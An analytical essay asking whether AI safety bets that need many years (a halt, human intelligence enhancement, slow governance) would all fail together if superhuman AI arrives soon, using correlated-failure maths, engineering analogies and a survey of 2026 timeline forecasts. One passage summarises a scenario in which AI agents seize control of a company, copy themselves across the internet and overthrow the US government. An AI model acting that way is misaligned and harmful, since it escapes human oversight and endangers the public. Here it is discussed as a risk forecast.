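# Do AI safety bets that need many years all fail together?

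## What are the three bets, and why do some people hold them together?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Much of the field is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. The leading AI companies are openly trying to build it. The most direct way to reduce the danger is to work on *alignment*, the task of making such a system reliably do what its makers intend.

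Some people in the field have concluded that nobody will solve alignment soon enough. They spread their effort over three other bets: campaigning for a halt to developing more capable AI, making human beings more intelligent, and slowly building the laws and institutions that could govern the technology. This looks like sensible diversification, but a critic can reply that all three bets need years to work and that there may not be enough time.

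### Why alignment might come too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds an especially blunt version of the premise behind the bets. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals of some kind, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

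So far, the argument shows that failing at alignment would be terrible, but not that alignment is out of reach. The bets also rest on a claim about time, which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made in a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum. He thought researchers would eventually solve alignment given a large effort, plausibly one lasting generations, but that time was running short. MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky (2023), was more pessimistic in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment*. He doubted that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without more intelligent people to do it, because present institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

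Plenty of people in the field doubt that alignment will take that long. In the online discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one commenter thought it might be solvable within ten years, perhaps much sooner. They argued that conceptual progress often comes suddenly. For example, physicists spent decades searching for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, and then special relativity did away with it. The commenter also estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their failures are weak evidence about how hard the problem is. Another participant, who defended MIRI's approach, conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise about time. That seems right, because anyone who expects alignment to be solved in time has far less reason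 to make the three bets.

### How MIRI moved from research to campaigning

MIRI has spent most of its history working on AI alignment, a problem it now thinks nobody will solve in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its first aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence leads to greater morality. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Several research programmes followed. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the latest, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

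After two years of regrouping, MIRI changed course in 2023. It put policy and communications ahead of research, and its policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One reason was that it had even less hope than before of a technical solution in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Another was that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. MIRI called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but pursued them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

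Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed with the decision. In a footnote to the same update, she argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

By the end of 2025 the change was well advanced. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team that drafts agreements and briefs officials. A small amount of alignment research continued. The communications team had spent much of the year on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping.

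### The three bets

**A halt** is an enforced stop to the development of AI more capable than today's most advanced ("frontier") systems. Its advocates write books, give interviews, meet legislators and draft treaty language. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* in March 2023, calls for a strict version, with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs (the computing jobs that produce new models) and no exception for governments or militaries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe applications. A successful halt would lower the risk directly, by keeping dangerous systems from being built. But in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher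 (2025) expect that a halt might have to last for decades before researchers could justify resuming. Other work would still have to be done during that time, and Barnett and Scher list among a halt's drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy".

**Human intelligence enhancement** means using biology or technology to produce people much more intelligent than today's most able. One route is reprogenetics, in which parents choose to select or edit the genomes of their future children. A more speculative one is whole-brain emulation, which would run a copy of a human mind on a computer. People who back this bet fund the science, carry it out, or try to connect scientists with funders. Yudkowsky and Soares explain its appeal in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement. They don't consider alignment unsolvable, but they think people at the present level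 of ability are nowhere near solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds clever. In their view, people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own errors in time, and would start out with ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not experts in the biology, that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and that it is reasonable to worry about enhanced people seizing power.

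**Slow governance work** means building laws, agencies, expertise and coalitions that take effect over years. People who do it advise on regulation, train officials, and develop ways to check whether companies or countries are keeping agreements. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that the recommendations in a strategy paper by RAND, an American research institute, include regulatory expertise, technology for verifying agreements, tools for seeing who holds how much computing power, and emergency plans. If this work succeeds, a government will notice a dangerous project early and have the legal power and skilled staff to act. RAND's declared aims include securing American geopolitical advantage as well as human survival, so a person can support much of this work without wanting to halt AI development. MIRI's governance team also does this kind of work. It contributed to the working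 groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI in 2024 and 2025, and it wants governments to build what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, whether or not anyone has decided to use them.

### Why the same people hold all three

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, think the bets have to come in order, with AI companies stopping first. The online supplement to their book says enhancement is not a plan for avoiding death "in 2028 or 2032". Enhanced researchers would need many years, perhaps decades, to work on alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not think those researchers could win a race against AI companies. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, both men also think people should not try to solve the technical side of alignment until they are more intelligent than they are today.

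In *Against SURA*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a similar sequence as the preferred plan of a wider group. Under this plan, which he calls Plan A, campaigners win a global pause, which they hope will last for decades, and researchers use the time to work on alignment or human intelligence amplification, another name for enhancement. Slow governance work belongs at the start, because a pause requires educated politicians and a means of verification.

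Other people hold all three bets to diversify. Nobody knows which will work, they require different skills, and a setback in embryo research doesn't hurt the chances of a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares also reason this way, but only about what should follow a shutdown. They call enhancement the most promising of several paths and advise humanity against "putting all its eggs in one basket".

### Timelines, lead times and hedges

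Whether the bets are separate depends partly on timing. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches a stated level. The level matters because people who seem to disagree about timelines are often talking about different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes, among other events, the moment when AI takes over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the moment when everyone is dead. The *default timeline* is the timeline if nobody deliberately slows development.

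A bet's *lead time* is the number of years between starting work and when that work can reduce the risk. For an enhancement programme that began today and started with embryos, the lead time would include finishing the laboratory research, producing enhanced children, waiting for them to grow up, and giving them time to make progress on alignment. A future in which superhuman AI arrives before the lead time is over is a short-timeline world for that bet, and the bet fails there however good the biology was.

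A *hedge* is a bet that succeeds in cases where your other bets fail. The number of bets matters less than whether the same circumstance would defeat them all. Suppose a tenant has no money and her rent is due on Friday. She has put her car up for sale, she has applied for a second job, and she is waiting for a tax refund. Each plan will probably bring in enough, and one can fail without affecting the others, so she is well protected against ordinary bad luck. But each takes about a month, so none will help by Friday, and neither would a fourth plan that took as long. Asking her sister for a loan might help, even if her sister is quite likely to refuse, because the money could arrive in time.

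### The charge, and two doubts about it

The objection to the three bets is that they all need many years. A worldwide halt takes years of persuasion and diplomacy, human enhancement takes decades, and institutions mature slowly. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, all three fail together, and anyone who spread their effort across them was less protected than they thought. Some advocates of the bets have made statements that support this objection. On a podcast in October 2026, Soares put the chance that humanity does not have a decade left at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter enthusiastic about genetic engineering wrote "All we need is time" and expected human supergeniuses in a few decades.

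Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, makes a similar but broader complaint. He thinks most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are following plans that are unlikely to pay off within the next 6 to 12 months, and he believes they may need to pay off by then. His remedy is to campaign for an aggressive slowdown or a pause within those months by putting pressure on AI companies and California's state government. His complaint therefore applies most strongly to enhancement, slow governance work, and those plans for a halt that rely on years of diplomacy.

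This raises a serious doubt about the charge, because a halt creates time. The default timeline assumes that nobody slows development, and a successful halt would make that assumption false. Similarly, if the tenant persuaded the landlord to wait until next month, the car and the refund would be useful again. But the halt would have to begin before the default timeline runs out and last long enough for the other two bets to work.

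The other doubt is about the deadline, since nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every kind of task) will arrive. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6, and one researcher said 52. Forecasts have shortened a great deal since then, but they still vary, and a bet that is worthless if AI arrives in two years could be worth a lot if it takes twenty. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than that. He also calls a plan bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they happen later.

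## How much protection is lost when bets share a deadline?

Nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, so calculating how much protection is lost to a shared deadline means averaging over the possible dates. The loss is large for bets that would probably work given enough time, and small for bets that would be unlikely to work even then.

### The formula and its ceiling

Let T be the number of years until superhuman AI arrives on the default timeline, and let pᵢ(T) be the chance that bet i succeeds if AI arrives in T years. For an enhancement programme, pᵢ(3) is practically zero, while pᵢ(40) might be considerable.

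Start with a single date, say T = 10. Bet i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ(10). If the bets have nothing in common except the date, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate failure chances, written Π(1 − pᵢ(10)). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product. To allow for uncertainty about the date, repeat the calculation for every possible T, weight each answer by P(T), the probability of that date, and add up the results:

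P(at least one bet succeeds) = Σ P(T) × [1 − Π(1 − pᵢ(T))]

If enhancement failed because AI arrived in three years, slow governance work probably failed too, so learning that one bet failed tells you something about the others. Averaging each bet's chance of failure across all dates and then multiplying those averages together ignores this link. I'll call the result the naive figure. It would be correct if the failures were independent.

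The chance that two bets both fail equals the product of their average failure chances plus their covariance, which measures how far the two failure chances rise and fall together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this standard result to AI models that check each other's code. The shortcut leaves out the covariance, which cannot be negative if one hidden factor pushes both failure chances in the same direction. Time is such a factor, provided that extra years never make a bet less likely to succeed. On that condition, the shortcut never underestimates the protection that two bets provide, and it usually overestimates it.

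The formula also implies a ceiling on protection. If none of the bets can work when AI arrives before a certain year, the bracket is zero for earlier dates and at most 1 for later ones. The chance that at least one bet succeeds therefore cannot exceed the probability that AI arrives after that year. Someone who puts that probability at 30% can get at most 30% protection from these bets, however many there are and however well people carry them out. If the lead times differ, the shortest one determines the ceiling.

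### Strong bets and weak bets

Suppose there are three bets and a 50% chance that the timeline is long enough for all of them. If the timeline is short, all three fail.

Strong bets each succeed 80% of the time in a long-timeline world. No bet succeeds in the other half of possible worlds, where timelines are short, so each strong bet has a 40% chance overall. If the three bets were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. But they all fail together when timelines are short. When timelines are long, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. The true chance is half of that, or 49.6%. The table compares these bets with weak ones, which each succeed only 20% of the time in a long-timeline world.

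| | Strong bets | Weak bets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each succeeds, given a long timeline | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that each succeeds overall | 40% | 10% |
| Naive figure for three bets | 78.4% | 27.1% |
| True figure for three bets | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| Correlation between any two bets | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| True figure with a fourth bet of the same kind | 49.9% | 29.5% |

A correlation of 0 means the bets' outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The strong bets are more correlated because the deadline causes most of their failures. Of a strong bet's 60% chance of failing, 50 points come from the deadline and 10 from the bet's own difficulties. Adding more bets protects only against those 10 points. A weak bet has a 90% chance of failing, and 40 of those points come from its own difficulties, so spreading effort over several weak bets still helps a fair amount.

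The charge of false diversification is therefore most damaging to people who are confident that each bet would work given time. MIRI, which has called its own policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, would lose little by ignoring the correlation. For weak bets, the chance of a long timeline matters much more than the correlation. If that chance fell from 50% to 10%, the probability that at least one of three weak bets succeeds would fall from 24.4% to 4.9%. Ignoring the correlation would then give 5.9%, which is only one percentage point too high.

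Choosing bets by expected value alone works when their benefits add up, as when two charities treat different patients. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended this approach to donors, arguing that correlated bets are not bad in themselves because most charitable bets help people directly, whereas investors can reinvest their returns. The approach works less well when the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe. With three strong bets, the expected number of successes is 1.2 whether or not the bets are correlated. But the shared deadline concentrates the successes in long-timeline worlds, where 2.4 bets succeed on average and one might have been enough.

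One success might not be enough, though, because some plans need several things to go right. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a halt first and enhancement afterwards. If a plan needed all three strong bets to succeed, the chance of that would be 6.4% (0.4³) if the bets were independent and 25.6% (half of 0.8³) if they shared a deadline. Correlation helps such a plan because it makes the bets more likely to succeed together.

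The ceiling also depends on the bets always needing many years, so that they have no chance in short-timeline worlds. If each strong bet had a 5% chance there, the joint figure would rise from 49.6% to 56.7%.

### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. They often make a system safer through redundancy, installing several components when one would do. A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single event or condition disables several of these components. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the 2011 Fukushima accident as a key example in its guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and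 Components* (2023). One event there disrupted all the safety systems, even though the plant had different kinds of equipment in different places.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple model of such failures, the beta-factor model, in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The model splits a component's failure probability, Q, into (1 − β)Q for failures that affect only that component and βQ for failures that disable the whole group. If a plant has three pumps and needs only one, the chance of losing all three is roughly ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ.

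If each of the three pumps fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a common cause, the chance rises to about one in a thousand under the beta-factor model. A fourth pump would barely change that, because almost all of the risk comes from the common cause. In the strong-bets example, the deadline accounts for five-sixths of each bet's failures, compared with the tenth that the common cause accounts for here.

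Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies something like the ceiling. It limits the reliability that a plant's operator can claim for any single system, however much redundancy the system contains. The limit is typically between one failure in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. An operator who needs higher reliability should consider adding a second system that works differently.

Separation can protect against some causes of shared failure. The NRC counted 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021, and its preliminary review found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. A fire or a maintenance mistake often stays in one unit. Separation likewise protects each of the three AI bets from problems specific to the others, but not from an early arrival of superhuman AI.

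### Programs that failed on the same tests

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Software engineers hoped this would provide the benefits of redundancy. The vote helps most if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

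Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

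Shared teaching did not explain the result, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistake. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one possible explanation, that certain parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

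Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the experimenters defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly modest, since they had tested only one application and said that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

A recent replication with AI coding agents supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests. In the million tests that followed, the programs had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In the most common mistake, a program computed the circle through three points when it needed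 the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, although much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting got rid of most of the individual errors and left a set of shared ones.

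A larger study of AI-written code suggests that superficial variety adds little protection. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. The share fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference, even when they asked for an unconventional solution. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, which were hard for all of them. A short timeline similarly makes all three AI bets harder.

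Researchers can at least test programs a million times. Even so, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. They also thought the arguments for assuming independence were too weak. There is far less evidence about the AI bets, because nobody can run the next twenty years more than once. The way to judge how correlated the bets are is to work out what each one needs to succeed and look for shared needs.

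### The same question in AI safety

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions so that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. This is better advice than just starting many projects, because projects that share a false assumption will fail together. The assumptions Krakovna listed included how closely future AI would resemble present systems and whether its designers would build it from separate parts, but not when it would arrive.

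Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and the other nine techniques add no protection. The three AI bets fall between these extremes because they share a deadline, but each can also fail for its own reasons even with plenty of time.

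Dung and Mai then compared seven real approaches to alignment against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest approaches to use with today's models shared almost all of their weaknesses. Extreme or sudden growth in AI's abilities threatened most of the seven approaches. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature, not on experiments. Sudden growth also differs from early arrival, since AI could improve slowly for decades and then leap ahead. Still, the analysis suggests that someone who gave up the three slow bets and returned to technical alignment would still face correlated failure. Dung and Mai say that political means of shaping AI's development may be "enormously valuable" for this reason.

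### A safeguard that changes the hazard

The comparison with engineering is weakest here. A spare generator does not stop a flood, and a second program does not make the radar data easier to interpret, but a successful halt to AI development would change the probabilities of the various arrival dates. The formula treats those probabilities as fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

Nuclear engineers also use measures that act on the hazard itself. The first of the five levels of protection in ONR's guide is to prevent abnormal operation and failure by design, and back-up equipment matters only if prevention fails. A halt is more like a flood wall than a spare generator, so the formula may understate its value to the other bets. But a halt has to be in place before the danger arrives, so its own chance of success still depends on the default timeline.

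## How many years do forecasts leave?

Published forecasts range from about one year to more than twenty. Some of that spread comes from people forecasting different events, but much of it is real disagreement. The shortest forecasts got much shorter in November 2026, largely because of one outside assessment of one AI company.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. From mid-August to late October, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models.

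METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The published evidence is mostly an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

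METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

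If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

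Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds speed-ups of this size implausible. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would have given up only 40% of headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that the newest models therefore make researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true figures to be higher. The survey also excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

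His other objection seems stronger. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of *top-expert-dominating AI* before 2028 at 35–65%.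 Such AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The group's April forecasts were for an easier milestone, the *automated coder*, AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for this was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, both expected a harder milestone sooner than they had expected the automated coder in April. Most of this change came after August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

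The November update used several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

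The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either could affect several of them at once. The group's own model also did badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup the group infers from METR's findings.

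Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave an even more urgent warning in November. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario, in which AI agents inside a company gain control of it, copy themselves across the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but he stresses that timelines are highly uncertain. He was describing a serious possibility rather than giving a median forecast.

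Other forecasts leave a little more time. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, by the end of 2028.

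A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. The panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), assuming the milestone arrives this century. That milestone is much broader than automating AI research but similar to top-expert-dominating AI, so definitions cannot explain most of the gap. However, the panel answered before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

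### Do current systems mostly copy human skill?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of reprogenetics, thinks people have become too confident in short timelines. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he objects, for example, to giving artificial general intelligence (AGI) a more than 80% chance of arriving within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean AI with *fluid intelligence*, the ability to work out new ideas, as opposed to *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge and skills that such thinking has already produced.

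Benson-Tilsen argues that today's systems acquired most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out. They tend to be good at tasks with plenty of human training data. They still need far more examples than people to learn something new, and they are worse at coming up with good new concepts. He accepts that training on checkable tasks and the speed of computers also contributed. But if copying explains most of the progress, rapid improvement doesn't show that researchers already have the ideas needed for AGI.

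He gives a similar answer to people who point out that AI is speeding up AI research. He expects the most important research to speed up much less, because coding was never what held it back. Faster coding would matter a great deal only if most of the remaining work were the kind AI can already speed up.

Recent results in mathematics are a problem for the argument about copying, because models could not simply have copied solutions that no human had found. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important problems by October, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

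A weaker version of Benson-Tilsen's argument still holds. Mathematical proofs can be checked, which gives models clear feedback to learn from, and a new proof may combine existing methods without needing a new concept. It is much harder to check whether a new research direction is worthwhile. METR's findings also count against his claim about AI research, but they mainly concern well-specified tasks. The evidence from 2026 should therefore move people towards shorter timelines, but it does not by itself justify his example of more than 80% confidence.

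### Would the effects arrive as quickly as the capabilities?

Even a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts at everything. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines often dispute this step. They think progress may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research, which takes time however good the researchers are. METR measured progress in automating AI research, so its report provides little evidence either way. Mowshowitz expects such AI to follow soon after a superhuman AI researcher, because that researcher could build its own successors.

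Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think human and organisational change will largely determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

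The economic evidence so far fits their view fairly well. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, even though its abilities have grown faster than most people expected. At the end of 2025, workers used AI for only about 5.7% of work tasks, though most forecasters had predicted 4%.

Slow adoption gives the three bets more time only against dangers that depend on adoption. If the main risk is that governments and businesses hand over too much control to AI, slow adoption could give years of warning. Christiano's scenario starts inside an AI company, with systems the public may never have used, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

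### How have past forecasts fared?

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

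This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' median of 2047, but it does not show the right date. Benchmarks and revenue are easier to measure than the arrival of AI that can do every professional job. A forecaster could underestimate the next year's benchmark scores and still be right that the last few obstacles to such AI will take decades to overcome.

The most aggressive forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts, but Lifland and Kokotajlo have reason to be careful about their most recent dates too.

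### How much time is left?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines. He thinks nobody has enough evidence to pin down when transformative AI will arrive, so people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and give serious weight to both very early and very late arrival. For example, suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 5% chance that at least 20 years remain while the other gives 50%. Your own estimate should be the average, 27.5%, which is high enough to matter for a bet that needs many years.

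How broad a forecast is doesn't by itself determine how much weight its later dates deserve. The 2026 evidence favours giving more weight to the next few years than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did in the spring, but it would be a mistake to rule out long timelines based on heavily redacted evidence from one company.

The table shows the chance that each milestone comes at least 2, 5, 10 or 20 years after December 2026. An asterisk marks a figure inferred from a median, a stated view or a nearby date, and a blank means the forecaster gave no suitable number. Soares's row uses his podcast remark from October. If a row's milestone is the real deadline for the three bets, its figures are also the ceilings described earlier, unless one of the bets delays AI.

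| Forecaster and milestone | At least 2 years | At least 5 years | At least 10 years | At least 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | Under 50%* | | | |
| AI Futures Project: top-expert-dominating AI | At most 65%* | | | |
| Clark: recursive self-improvement | 40% | | | |
| Sentinel: superhuman AI | About 50%* | | | |
| Patel: superintelligence | | Under 50%* | | |
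| Soares: the end of humanity | | | Under 50% | |
| Benson-Tilsen: AGI with fluid intelligence | | | At least 20%* | |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters: AI better than 90th-percentile professionals, if it arrives this century | | | | About 50%* |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: the same milestone and condition | | | | Over 50%* |

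## Could human intelligence enhancement arrive in time?

Human intelligence enhancement could not arrive in time if the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right. Enhancement that starts with embryos needs at least 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, even if biologists finished the laboratory work tomorrow. Methods for adults would avoid that wait, but nobody has one that works.

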